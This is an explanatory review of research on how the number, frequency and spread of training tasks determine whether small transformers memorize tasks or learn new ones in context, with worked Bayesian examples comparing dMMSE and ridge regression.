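# Task diversity and whether transformers memorize tasks or learn in context

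## What does it mean to memorize tasks or to learn them in context?

A transformer is a kind of neural network that takes in a sequence of items, such as the words of a text, and predicts what comes next. Almost all current language models are transformers. They can do in-context learning, which means doing a task after a few examples of it in the input, without any change to the network. Given the lines "France: Paris" and "Japan: Tokyo", followed by "Kenya:", a language model will continue with "Nairobi".

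There are two possible explanations for this. The network may have stored the task during training, so that the examples only indicate which stored task applies. That must be what happens with capitals, since nothing about France or Japan reveals the capital of Kenya. Or the network may have learned a general method for working out rules from examples, which would also work for rules absent from its training data, such as a newly invented code. The two are hard to tell apart when a network is trained on internet text, because nobody has a full list of the tasks the text contains. Researchers therefore train small transformers on a chosen number of artificial tasks and test which explanation holds. The result depends heavily on the number of tasks.

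### Training a transformer

A transformer's output depends on its weights, a large set of adjustable numbers that start out random. During training, the network receives sequences and predicts each item from the items before it. A loss function scores every prediction. For words, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next word, and for numbers it is usually the squared error. An algorithm called gradient descent then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over hundreds of thousands of steps. The only objective is to lower the training loss, which is the average loss on the training data, and no term in that objective rewards or penalizes memorization. After training, the weights stay fixed.

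Inside the network, each position in the sequence has a vector (a list of numbers), which each layer updates in two steps. First, attention heads move information between positions. Each head compares the current position with earlier ones and brings in information from those that match, by their content or by their place in the sequence. Then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each position separately. An earlier example can therefore influence a later prediction only through attention.

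### Tasks are not sequences

In this literature, a task is a fixed rule that generates sequences. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023), each task is a linear regression problem defined by a vector w of eight numbers. A sequence consists of up to 16 pairs (x, y), where x is a random input and y is w·x plus random noise, and the network has to predict each y. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026), a task is a Markov chain, a table that gives the probabilities of the next state for each of ten states. In image experiments, a task can be as small as the pairing of one item with one label. Task diversity, M, is the number of distinct tasks in the training set.

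A network can memorize all M tasks without memorizing a single sequence. Raventós and colleagues drew new inputs and new noise for every training sequence, so none of the 128 million sequences in their standard run (500,000 steps of 256 sequences) repeated. But they reused the task vectors. With M = 64, each vector generated about two million sequences, which gave the network ample opportunity to store it in the weights.

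Such a network still needs the context, because only the (x, y) pairs in a new sequence show which of the 64 vectors produced it. Gibson and colleagues describe a similar process for Markov chains, in which a memorizing network uses the sequence to identify the chain and then retrieves that chain's stored transition probabilities, even if the sequence wasn't in its training data. Memorizing tasks therefore differs from the more familiar kind of memorization, in which a model reproduces passages of its training text.

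In-context learning in the strict sense means solving a task that was absent from training by using examples in the input, without changing the weights. In in-weights learning, the network instead uses associations stored in its weights during training. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) defines in-context learning more broadly, as any use of the context that improves predictions. By that definition, a transformer that uses the context only to recognize a stored task is also learning in context.

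### Two known urns and an unknown one

Probability theory gives an exact description of both solutions. Suppose urn A holds 75% red balls and 25% blue, and urn B holds the reverse. Someone picks an urn by a coin toss and draws balls from it, putting each one back. What is the probability that the next ball is red?

Before any draw, each urn has probability 1/2. These starting probabilities are the prior. If the first ball is red, the probabilities become 3/4 for A and 1/4 for B, because urn A produces a red ball three times as often as urn B. These updated probabilities are the posterior. The Bayesian prediction of the probability that the next ball is red averages the two urns' predictions, weighted by the posterior: 3/4 × 0.75 + 1/4 × 0.25 = 0.625. Every further red ball multiplies the odds in favor of A by three, and every blue ball divides them by three.

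If the urn could instead hold any share of red from 0 to 100%, with every share equally likely in advance, the prior covers a continuous range rather than two points. Averaging over that range, the probability that the next ball is red is the number of red balls drawn plus one, divided by the number of draws plus two. (With more than two colors, the divisor is the number of draws plus the number of colors.) After one red ball, the prediction is 2/3. This method counts the balls drawn and contains no information about any particular urn.

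The two-urn method predicts better when the true urn is one of its two candidates and there are few draws, while the counting method can predict better when the true urn is neither. Suppose the true urn is A, and eight draws give six red balls and two blue. The odds for A are then 81 to 1, and the two-urn method predicts red with probability 0.744, very close to the true 0.75. The counting method reaches only 0.70, because it lacks the information about the possible urns that makes up for a short sequence. Now suppose the draws come from a third urn with 60% red balls, and 100 draws give 60 red and 40 blue. The counting method predicts red with probability 0.598, while the two-urn method gives odds of about 3.5 billion to one for A over B and predicts 0.75. More draws from the third urn would not help the two-urn method, because it assigns that urn's composition a prior probability of zero.

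Wurgaft and colleagues trained transformers on problems of this kind, with between 4 and 4,096 urns. They define the two solutions as Bayesian predictors with different priors. The memorizing predictor's prior covers only the M training tasks, so it infers from the context which of them is present and predicts accordingly. The generalizing predictor's prior covers the whole distribution from which the experimenters drew those tasks, which makes it the best predictor for a new task.

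Linear regression also has a memorizing predictor and a generalizing one. The memorizing predictor is the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator, or dMMSE, which averages the M stored vectors and gives most weight to those that fit the examples in the context. The generalizing predictor is ridge regression, which fits a new vector to the examples by least squares, with a penalty on large coefficients.

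When all tasks come from the M training tasks, the memorizing predictor has the lowest possible expected loss. A transformer that follows the generalizing predictor therefore does not reach the lowest possible training loss. Researchers disagree over whether its behavior still counts as Bayesian, because its implicit prior does not match its training data.

### Telling the two apart

Both predictors do well on tasks from the training set, so the most direct way to tell them apart is to test on newly drawn tasks. Raventós and colleagues measure a trained network's error on fresh sequences from the M training vectors and on sequences from vectors newly drawn from the same bell-shaped distribution. A network that follows dMMSE has a low error on the training vectors and a high one on the new vectors, like the two-urn method applied to the third urn.

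Error alone becomes a blunt instrument when M is large. With thousands of stored urns, some of them will lie close to any new urn, and the memorizing predictor then does tolerably well on new tasks too. The remedy is to compute what both predictors would answer on the same sequence and to see which answer the network's output resembles. Wurgaft and colleagues turn this into a single number:

relative distance = ½ × (1 + (distance to generalizing − distance to memorizing) / distance between the two predictors)

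The measure is 0 for a network that matches the generalizing predictor and 1 for one that matches the memorizing predictor. It is meaningful only if the network lies somewhere on a line between the two. This condition can fail early in training, when a network may give the same answer to every input.

*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) uses a different test, based on image classification. The images come from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. Each sequence shows eight labeled images and then a ninth, the query, whose label the network has to predict. Each character keeps the same label throughout training. In many sequences, the query's character also appears three times among the eight labeled images. The network can then either recall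 the character's label from its weights or find a matching image in the context and copy its label.

On such training sequences both routes give the same answer, so the tests use sequences where only one route works. To measure in-context learning, Chan and colleagues show the network four drawings each of two characters held out from training, and randomly assign the labels 0 and 1 to the characters in each sequence. The network can learn the labels only from the context, and guessing is right half the time. To measure in-weights learning, they use the training labels but leave the query's character out of the context, so there is nothing to copy and a guess is right about once in 1,600 times. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) makes the in-context test stricter by using characters that did occur in training, but with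 labels that contradict the ones the network learned. Recall then gives a wrong answer, and only a network that copies from the context scores above chance.

Memorization differs slightly here from memorization in regression. The query image alone determines which stored pairing applies, so a network can answer from its weights and ignore the context. A regression input x contains no information about the vector w, so the dMMSE predictor has to use the examples. The tests also make in-context and in-weights learning look more distinct than they are. In-context learning can use stored information, as Singh and colleagues point out, and what looks like recall may be crude copying from the context.

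Researchers have also used conflicting labels to study large language models, for which they can't be sure that any task is new. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) separates task recognition from task learning by changing the labels in the examples. If the labels are random, the pairing of inputs with labels contains no information, so any accuracy above chance must come from recognizing a familiar task, such as judging the sentiment of a review. If arbitrary symbols replace the usual labels, the model has to learn the new pairing from the examples. Pan and colleagues concede that a model might still translate the symbols back into a concept it had already stored, which would be an elaborate form of recognition.

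### Where the question came from

The term "in-context learning" goes back to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's language model with 175 billion weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues gave the model a description of a task, usually with 10 to 100 examples, and let it continue the text. It translated, answered questions and unscrambled words without further training. They chose the term to leave open whether the model learns a task from scratch or recognizes it from training, and they listed this uncertainty among the limitations of their work. They guessed that the answer varies by task. Translation must be learned in training, since a few examples can't contain a whole language, while unscrambling words or using a newly invented word seemed more likely to be learned from scratch.

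A year later, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed a theory that supports the recognition view in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. A document usually sticks to one subject and one format. A short biography, for example, tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict such text well, a model has to infer what kind of document it is in, which they call the document's latent concept. A prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was" triggers the same inference. The examples raise the posterior probability of the biography concept, and the model continues the text accordingly. Xie and colleagues proved that this works under certain conditions, even though a bare list of names and nationalities looks unlike a real biography. One condition is that the prompt's concept belongs to the family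 of concepts behind the training data.

They also trained transformers on a small artificial data set built from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number of examples in the prompt, as the theory predicts. In-context learning failed when the prompts came from five concepts absent from training. In the terms of the later regression work, these transformers behaved like a memorizing predictor with M = 5.

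Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) found evidence for learning in context in a still simpler setting. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, they trained transformers on linear functions with 20-dimensional inputs instead of text, drawing a new random function for every training sequence. On functions that were not in its training data, the trained network was nearly as accurate as least squares, the best possible method for this problem. After 40 examples its error was 0.0006, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. Memorization cannot explain this, because the best match for a new function among the 32 million in its training data would still have left an error of about 0.2.

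Garg and colleagues then limited the number of functions used in training. A network trained on 10,000 distinct functions did almost as well on new ones as a network trained on an unlimited supply, and one trained on 1,000 retained some of the ability. The networks had learned a method that worked on functions outside the training set, even though they could in principle have stored the whole set.

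## How many training tasks does a transformer need before it can solve new ones?

Raventós and colleagues found that a transformer needed somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 training tasks before it could solve new linear regression tasks with eight coefficients. A smaller network in the same study needed only about 3,000, and a network trained by another group needed a few hundred, so the number depends heavily on the setup. It is more surprising that there is a threshold at all, because memorizing the training tasks gives the lowest possible training loss however many there are, yet networks trained on enough tasks end up following the general method.

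In these experiments, each training sequence combined one of M fixed task vectors with 16 fresh inputs and fresh noise. M went up to about a million. Raventós and colleagues drew the eight coefficients of each task vector from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and drew the inputs from the same distribution. The noise had variance 0.25, compared with about 8 for w·x. The network predicted every y from the pairs before it, so it had no examples for its first prediction and 15 for its last. The standard network had eight layers and a vector of 128 numbers at each position.

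### The two predictors in numbers

The memorizing predictor, dMMSE, starts by checking how badly each stored vector fits the examples in the context. For the stored vector wᵢ, let Eᵢ be the sum of its squared errors, (y − wᵢ·x)², over those examples. With noise variance σ², the estimate is

ŵ = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + p_M w_M, where pᵢ = exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²) / [exp(−E₁ / 2σ²) + … + exp(−E_M / 2σ²)]

Each pᵢ is the posterior probability of task i, assuming all M tasks were equally likely at the start. The prediction for a new input x is ŵ·x. Because of the exponential, a vector that fits slightly worse than the best one soon loses almost all its weight as examples accumulate.

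Ridge regression looks for the vector w that minimizes the sum of squared errors on the examples plus σ² times the squared length of w. The solution is

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where the rows of the matrix X are the inputs in the context, y is the list of their targets and I is the identity matrix. The training vectors do not appear anywhere in this formula. The penalty pulls the estimate toward zero, because coefficients near zero are the most common under the bell curve. Its strength also follows from the setup: with coefficients of variance 1, a penalty of exactly σ² gives the lowest expected error on new tasks.

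An example with a single coefficient shows how much the dMMSE and ridge estimates can differ. Suppose there are only two training tasks, w = +1 and w = −1, the noise variance is σ² = 0.25, and the context contains one example, x = 1 and y = 0.5. The prediction error is 0.5 for task +1 and 1.5 for task −1, so the squared errors are 0.25 and 2.25. Dividing these by 2σ² = 0.5 gives 0.5 and 4.5. The odds in favor of +1 are then e⁴, or about 55 to 1, and the two tasks have probabilities 0.982 and 0.018. The dMMSE estimate is 0.982 × 1 + 0.018 × (−1), or about 0.96. With one coefficient, the ridge estimate is the sum of x times y divided by the sum of x² plus σ², or 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.40.

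| Examples in the context | dMMSE estimate of w | Ridge estimate of w |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| One example, x = 1, y = 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| Four such examples | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| One example, x = 1, y = 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

If the true task is +1, the value y = 0.5 contains a noise term of −0.5, which is one standard deviation and therefore a common error. The dMMSE estimate hardly changes, because the only other possible task is −1 and 0.5 is much closer to +1. Ridge doesn't restrict the coefficient to those two values, so the low y gives a smaller estimate. Even when the example contains no noise, as in the last row, ridge shrinks the estimate toward zero, to 0.80.

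Now suppose the true task is a new one, w = 0.5, and four noiseless examples give y = 0.5 each time. Ridge is off by only 0.03, and more examples would bring it closer to 0.5. The dMMSE estimate is off by 0.5. More examples cannot help it, because they only raise the probability of +1, which is already close to one.

### From 64 tasks to 32,768

With up to about 64 training tasks, the standard network's error closely followed dMMSE's. The network predicted about as well as any method could on the training tasks but did much worse than ridge on newly drawn ones.

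With more tasks, the network's predictions gradually diverged from dMMSE's. Its error fell well below dMMSE's on new tasks but rose above it on the training tasks, even though the training objective rewards accuracy on those. With tens of thousands of tasks, its error on new tasks was about the same as ridge's, which is the lowest possible.

The dMMSE predictor also approaches ridge as M grows, because a very large sample of vectors resembles the bell curve it came from. But at the values of M considered here, the stored tasks are still too far apart for the network to solve new tasks by using a near match from memory. A vector with eight such coefficients has a typical length of about 2.8, and its nearest neighbor among 16,384 random vectors is usually about 1 away. Using the neighbor in place of the true vector adds a squared error of about 1, four times the noise variance. On new tasks,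 dMMSE was still clearly worse than ridge at this point, while the network was not.

### What more data does on each side of the threshold

The errors change gradually with M, so they do not show at which value of M the network switches. Raventós and colleagues found a sharper criterion by keeping the tasks the same and adding more training sequences.

One would expect more data to help memorization at every M, because the network sees more sequences from each stored vector and memorizing the vectors gives the lowest training loss. To test this, Raventós and colleagues raised the number of sequences per training step from 256 to 512 and then to 1,024, training for 500,000 steps each time. They then measured the average squared difference between the network's predictions and those of dMMSE and of ridge on the same inputs.

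As expected, with up to 16,384 tasks (2¹⁴), more data moved the network's predictions on the training tasks toward dMMSE. From 1,024 tasks to 16,384, it also moved them away from ridge. From 32,768 tasks (2¹⁵) on, more data instead moved the network closer to ridge, on both training tasks and new ones. The diversity threshold, the number of tasks at which the effect of more data reverses, therefore lies between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ in this setup.

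Too little repetition probably doesn't explain the reversal. Even with 32,768 tasks, each vector generated about 3,900 sequences in the runs with the least data and about 15,600 in those with the most. The additional sequences made the network's behavior less specific to these vectors.

The threshold is therefore the number of tasks above which more training makes a network better at new tasks instead of worse. It indicates little about how well the network performs. A network trained on 8,192 tasks is below the threshold but still does far better than dMMSE on new tasks, although more training on the same 8,192 tasks would make it worse at new ones. Raventós and colleagues conclude that a larger data set does not by itself improve in-context learning, and that below the threshold it makes in-context learning worse unless the number of tasks also grows.

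They also infer that with unlimited data the gradual change would become sudden, with networks below the threshold ending up at dMMSE and those above it at ridge. They extrapolate this from runs whose amounts of data differ by a factor of four, or eight for a smaller network. The observed reversal does not depend on this extrapolation.

### Too little training, or imprecise memories?

Raventós and colleagues tested whether networks above the threshold only need more time to memorize their tasks. They doubled the number of training steps to a million instead of enlarging the batches, and the threshold did not move. They also trained networks on the same total number of sequences in batches of 128, 256 or 512, with correspondingly more or fewer steps. These networks behaved identically, so the amount of data matters, not how it is divided into steps.

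They used a smaller network for a longer test, with four layers and 64 numbers per position. Its threshold lies between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. They trained it for two million steps on about a billion sequences, eight times as many as in the standard run, and the threshold again did not move.

In these long runs, networks trained on few tasks first moved closer to ridge, then turned away toward dMMSE. The training step at which they were closest to ridge grew roughly as M^0.47 for up to 1,024 tasks, so doubling the number of tasks delayed the turn by about 39%. For every M above 1,024, the distance to ridge kept shrinking until training ended, although the same rule would have put the turn for 4,096 tasks at a little under twice the step for 1,024. Above the threshold, the learning curves closely resembled that of a network that received a new vector for every sequence and so had nothing to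 memorize.

This break in the pattern is good evidence that the networks above the threshold were not just slower, but it is not conclusive. Raventós and colleagues point out that the runs were finite and that the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, fell to zero by the end. A late turn would therefore have had little room to develop. The rule also stopped holding at 1,024 tasks, below the small network's threshold of about 3,000. Wurgaft and colleagues reject the conclusion because, in their own runs, networks above the threshold also kept moving closer to the memorizing predictor.

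The network might instead store all the tasks, but imprecisely. Imprecise memory might predict better on new tasks than exact memory, because it leaves some probability for vectors near the stored ones. To test this, Raventós and colleagues built a smoothed version of dMMSE, which replaces each stored vector with a narrow Gaussian centered on it. They chose the width that gave the lowest error on new tasks, an advantage that no network gets from its training data. With 8,192 or more training tasks, the network still did better than the smoothed predictor. This rules out storage with the same imprecision for every task at that level of diversity, but the network may still store tasks imprecisely when there are fewer of them.

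They also tested the networks on tasks between two training tasks, moving step by step from one training vector to the other and rescaling each intermediate vector to the pair's average length. The midpoint is usually far from anything in the training set. A network trained on 32 tasks followed dMMSE along the whole path and did much worse than ridge in the middle. With 1,024 training tasks, the network was better than dMMSE at the midpoint but still worse than ridge. With 32,768, it matched ridge there too, so its accuracy did not depend on being close to a training task.

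Raventós and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with coefficients from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and more extreme values than a Gaussian. Ridge is no longer the best predictor for new tasks in that case, so they compared the networks with one trained on an unlimited supply of Laplace tasks. The threshold was again between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵, and above it more data brought the networks closer to this reference network. The networks thus approach the best method for the distribution behind the training tasks, which is ridge when that distribution is Gaussian.

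### What moves the threshold

Raventós and colleagues found thresholds of roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ tasks for 8, 16 and 32 coefficients, so doubling the coefficients about doubled the number of tasks needed. For these runs they used a larger network with 12 layers, gave it twice as many examples as there were coefficients and raised the noise in proportion to the signal. The threshold would grow far faster if a network had to see tasks from every region of the space of possible tasks. Just one training vector for every combination of plus and minus signs would require at least 256 vectors with 8 coefficients, 65,536 with 16 and about 4.3 billion with 32.

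The tested values of M were powers of two, so each threshold is uncertain by about a factor of two. Three such thresholds can't distinguish exactly linear growth from slightly faster or slower growth, but they do exclude exponential growth. At about a million tasks (2²⁰), the network's distance from ridge was nearly the same for every number of coefficients, while dMMSE moved further from ridge as the number of coefficients increased, because a million stored tasks covered less of the space.

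*Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a drastically simplified transformer, which has no MLP and leaves out the usual normalization step in its attention layer. The model's error can be calculated exactly when the number of coefficients is very large. In this model, too, the transition from memorization to in-context learning occurs when the number of training tasks grows in proportion to the number of coefficients. This support for linear growth is limited, because the simplified network can't carry out the dMMSE calculation and so memorizes more crudely than a full transformer.

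The threshold also depends on the size of the network, but only up to a point. In the small network, lengthening the vectors at each position or adding layers raised the threshold. In the standard network, whose threshold was already about eight times as high, longer vectors made no difference. Raventós and colleagues suggest that the small network is still in the range where size affects the threshold, and the standard network is beyond it. A larger network can therefore need more varied training data than a smaller one before it learns the general method.

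Weight decay has the opposite effect. This common addition to training shrinks all the weights a little at every step, which favors solutions with small weights. Raventós and colleagues varied its strength over three orders of magnitude and found that the threshold fell steadily as the strength increased, so networks learned the general method, ridge regression, from fewer tasks. But with stronger weight decay, the networks above the threshold also matched ridge regression less closely. Since the threshold exists without any weight decay, they suspect that ordinary training already implicitly favors some solutions in a similar way.

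*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) found that far fewer tasks were enough for almost the same problem. It also used eight coefficients and 16 examples, but with half the noise variance and a two-layer network. The networks followed dMMSE when trained on up to 128 tasks and ridge when trained on 362 or more. With 182 or 256 tasks, they ended up between the two.

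Part of the gap between 362 and 16,384 comes from a difference in criteria. Carroll and colleagues measured which predictor each network resembled at the end of training, not whether more data would move it toward or away from that predictor. By a similar criterion, the standard network of Raventós and colleagues began to move away from dMMSE at about 64 tasks, but needed many more tasks to complete the change. The studies also differed in network depth and noise, and the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

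*MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (2024) reports the same switch from dMMSE to ridge in networks made only of MLP layers, without attention, although the transformer switched at a somewhat smaller number of tasks. The distribution of the training tasks also matters. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) adjusted the set of tasks to resemble a bell curve more closely, and transformers then kept to the general method throughout training with just 256 tasks.

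### An earlier result with scrambled images

Half a year before the regression experiments, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) varied the number of image classification tasks in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*. They made the tasks from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each task they drew a random matrix, which replaces every pixel with a weighted sum of all the pixels, and randomly reassigned the ten labels. In one task, all the threes may have the label 7. The scrambled images look like noise to a person, but two threes scrambled with the same matrix still resemble each other more than a three and an eight do, so a model can learn the task from examples. This method also provides a practically unlimited supply of tasks.

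The transformer received sequences of 100 scrambled images from one task and had to predict each label from the images and labels before it. Kirsch and colleagues subtracted a trained network's accuracy on the first image of a sequence from its accuracy on the last. A large difference means that the network uses the examples. They computed this difference for tasks from the training set, new scramblings of MNIST, and scrambled images of clothing from Fashion-MNIST.

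The results fell into three phases as the number of tasks grew. With few tasks, accuracy on the training tasks was high from the first image and did not improve over the sequence. A single scrambled image can show which matrix produced it, so the network could answer from its weights alone. With more tasks, accuracy did improve over the sequence, but only on training tasks, so the network must have used the examples to recognize a stored task. With still more tasks, accuracy also improved on new scramblings and on the images of clothing. Kirsch and colleagues needed at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network to see this last improvement.

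In regression, even a network that has memorized its training tasks needs examples to recognize which one it is solving, so nothing corresponds to answering from the first image alone. The dMMSE predictor corresponds to the middle phase in Kirsch and colleagues' results, where examples help only with memorized tasks.

Transformers trained on many tasks learned a fairly general method. After training on about 34 million scramblings of MNIST and seeing 99 examples of a new task, a transformer classified the next image correctly 74% of the time for digits and 62% for clothing, where guessing would give 10%. An ordinary classifier trained by gradient descent on the same number of examples reached 70% and 51%. Both did much worse on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs that is hard to learn to classify from only a hundred examples. The transformer reached 19% and the ordinary classifier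 15%.

Near the transition, whether a network memorized or generalized depended on chance. Kirsch and colleagues trained a small transformer 32 times for each number of tasks, each time with a different random seed, which determines the initial weights and the other random choices in training. Almost every run clearly either memorized or generalized. With fewer than about 6,000 tasks, all the runs memorized. From about 6,000 on, some generalized, and with clearly more tasks all of them did. An average over these runs would show gradual improvement, even though hardly any single network was halfway between the two solutions. When they measured the error on new tasks, the runs formed two distinct groups for MNIST and for a collection of Japanese characters, but the change was much smoother for Fashion-MNIST.

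Unlike in the regression experiments, the runs that generalized had a lower training loss than the runs that memorized. As the number of tasks grew, storing them all became harder for the small transformer, and a general method then gave a lower training loss than an incomplete memory of them. In the regression experiments, a network that follows ridge has a higher training loss than one that follows dMMSE, so only the regression result shows that a network can learn the general method even when this gives it a higher training loss.

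More tasks did not always help in the image experiments either. With many tasks, the loss often stayed almost level for a long time, in one case about 35,000 steps, before it suddenly dropped and the network began to learn from the examples. This plateau was longer with more tasks and shorter with larger batches. After 50,000 steps, networks trained with small batches on very many tasks had often neither memorized nor generalized. A network can therefore fail on new tasks either because it was trained on too few tasks or because it had too little training for a large number of them.

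Kirsch and colleagues tried to get networks that had memorized because of too few tasks to switch to the general method late in training. In some other problems, networks that have memorized their training data suddenly begin to generalize after much further training, especially with strong weight decay. This is called grokking. The team tested three strengths of weight decay on networks trained with 1,024 and with 16,384 scramblings of Fashion-MNIST, and none of the networks switched. Elsewhere in the same study, 8,192 tasks had been enough, while 16,384 were too few here, which is further evidence that the number needed depends heavily on the setup.

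## Which features of the training data matter besides the number of tasks?

Two training sets with the same number of tasks can produce very different networks. Transformers learn in context more readily when each task is rare but recurs within a sequence, and they solve a wider range of new tasks when the training tasks cover a wide range. Researchers can calculate some of these effects exactly in a simplified transformer, which switches from memorizing to learning in context when there are as many training tasks as coefficients per task. That would mean 8 tasks in the setup where a trained transformer needed more than 16,000.

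### Clusters and rare items

An unusual surname may be absent from thousands of documents and then occur twenty times in one. This clustering, called burstiness, is typical of language and much other natural data. Chan and colleagues suspected that it helps explain why language models learn in context even though they aren't explicitly trained to. When a rare word keeps recurring, a model can often predict better from the word's earlier occurrences than from anything stored in its weights.

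The test used sequences of eight labeled Omniglot characters and a query, drawn from a total of M characters. In a bursty sequence, the query's character appears three times among the eight. A second character also appears three times, so the network can't succeed by always giving the most common label. In the other sequences the characters are random, so when M is 1,600, the query's character is among the eight in only about one sequence in 200. The share of bursty sequences therefore determines how often copying a label from the context works, while recall from the weights can work on every sequence.

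The larger the share of bursty sequences, the better the networks learned in context and the worse they recalled labels from their weights. In most of the other experiments, 90% of the sequences were bursty. A network with perfect recall could answer every training sequence, while one that copied labels from the context could answer only about nine in ten, so recall would give a lower training loss. Yet networks trained for 500,000 steps on 12,800 equally common characters learned to copy and did not learn to recall.

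In-context learning required a large number of characters as well as burstiness. Chan and colleagues raised the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by rotating and mirroring the images. With each increase, in-context learning improved and recall got worse. Each character also appears less often when there are more of them, but this does not fully explain the effect. Even at the same number of appearances per character, a network trained on 1,600 characters was much slower to memorize the labels. The step to 12,800 is harder to interpret, because some characters look the same when rotated or mirrored, so one image can have two labels.

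Ambiguous labels by themselves favor in-context learning. In another experiment, each character had several possible labels, and one of them, chosen at random, applied throughout a sequence. Many words similarly have several meanings but usually keep one within a text. The more labels each character had, the better the networks learned in context, since only the context shows which label applies.

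Chan and colleagues also varied how much the images of one character differ from each other, which they call within-class variation. At the lowest level, a character was always the same image. At intermediate levels they added random noise to the pixels, and at the highest level they used all 20 drawings of the character, each by a different person. More variation makes a character harder to recognize, whether the model recalls its label from training or copies it from the context, so they were surprised that it tended to improve in-context learning. The variation evidently hindered recall more than copying.

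### Common and rare tasks in one training set

In these experiments a network learned either to copy or to recall, while large language models do both. Chan and colleagues found that unequal frequencies can lead a network to learn both. Word frequencies in many languages roughly follow Zipf's law, in which a word's frequency is proportional to 1 divided by its rank, so the tenth most common word is about a tenth as frequent as the most common one. More generally, the frequency is proportional to 1/rank^α, and a larger α means a more skewed distribution.

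With 12,800 characters and α = 0, all characters are equally common, and any ten of them account for 0.08% of the images. With α = 1, the ten most common account for about 29%. With α = 3, the three most common account for 97%.

As the exponent rose, in-context learning declined and recall of the ten most common characters improved. Networks did well at both at α = 1. Recall of the other characters stayed at chance at every exponent, so a network trained at α = 1 memorizes the labels of the most common characters and relies on the context for the rest. Chan and colleagues point out that the best exponent may well differ in other setups, so its match with natural language could be a coincidence.

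The combination is also less reliable than the main test suggests, because that test measures only which of the two labels in the context the network prefers. When any label was allowed, the networks trained at α = 1 still used the context well enough to score above chance, but they did noticeably worse because they often gave a label that was not in the context.

The same data did not have this effect on two older designs that Chan and colleagues trained, a simple recurrent network and an LSTM. Both process a sequence one item at a time and have no attention. Neither scored above chance on the in-context test in any of the 15 training configurations for each design and depth. But attention is not necessary for every kind of in-context learning, since networks made only of MLP layers have learned regression in context.

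### How widely the tasks are spread

Training can include many tasks, each appearing rarely, that are still nearly identical. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) varies the similarity of regression tasks. Each task is a vector of ten coefficients with length 1, so it is a point on the surface of a ten-dimensional sphere. The training tasks come from a cap, the set of all points within an angle φ of a fixed pole. On a globe, φ = 90° would give the northern hemisphere and φ = 180° the whole surface. The angle φ is the measure of diversity. Every training sequence has a new task from the cap, so the number of tasks, M, is practically unlimited.

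They trained a separate network for each φ from 15° to 180°, in steps of 15°, and tested it on tasks at various distances from the pole. Networks trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well only on tasks inside the cap. Networks trained on wider caps did about equally well everywhere, even near the opposite pole. When the targets contained noise with variance 0.25, this transition moved to about 135°.

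For a network trained on the 120° cap, a test task 175° from the pole is at least 55° from any possible training task. Answering with the nearest possible training task would give a squared error of about 0.85, on a scale where always answering zero gives 1. The best predictor for the training distribution cannot do better, because its prior excludes every task outside the cap. The transformer did much better, behaving as if its prior were broader than its training data, as the networks of Raventós and colleagues did when they followed ridge regression.

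In ten dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies close to the equator, so the 120° cap covers about 94% of it and the 135° cap more than 99%. The networks therefore generalized from most of the task space to a small remainder, although that remainder is a single region far from the center of the training tasks. But the covered share alone does not determine the transition. Goddard and colleagues also found it near 120° with only three coefficients, where the same cap covers 75% of the surface. The transition also did not move when they used two or three layers instead of ten. They have no theory that predicts the angle.

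With few examples in the context, networks trained on narrow caps were more accurate than least squares on tasks from their cap, because they had already learned roughly where the task vector points. Networks trained on caps of 120° or more performed about as well as least squares. A plausible reason for the transition is that knowing the cap helps less as the cap grows, so specializing in it lowers the training loss by less.

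Goddard and colleagues then limited the number of tasks as well. They trained 480 networks, four for every combination of 12 cap sizes and 10 values of M from 4 to 2,048. They counted a network as successful if its error was below 1% of the largest possible error. The results form three regions.

| Training tasks | New tasks inside the cap | New tasks far outside the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Few | Fails | Fails |
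| Many, from a narrow cap | Succeeds | Fails |
| Many, from a wide cap | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The boundary of the last region runs diagonally across the diagram, so the effect of M depends on the width of the cap. Training on a few tasks from a wide cap gave poor results even on new tasks inside the cap. Goddard and colleagues suggest that the density of the training tasks matters, since the same number of tasks is spread more thinly in a wider cap.

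Similar transitions occurred with other kinds of tasks, but at different angles. When the network classified inputs into two classes, the transition came at about 135°. When the targets came from a small nonlinear network, it came at about 60° or 135°, depending on how the researchers drew that network's weights. When they restricted the inputs x to a cap but drew tasks from the whole sphere, a less clear transition appeared at about 105°, so the inputs need some variety too.

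### Tasks that share directions

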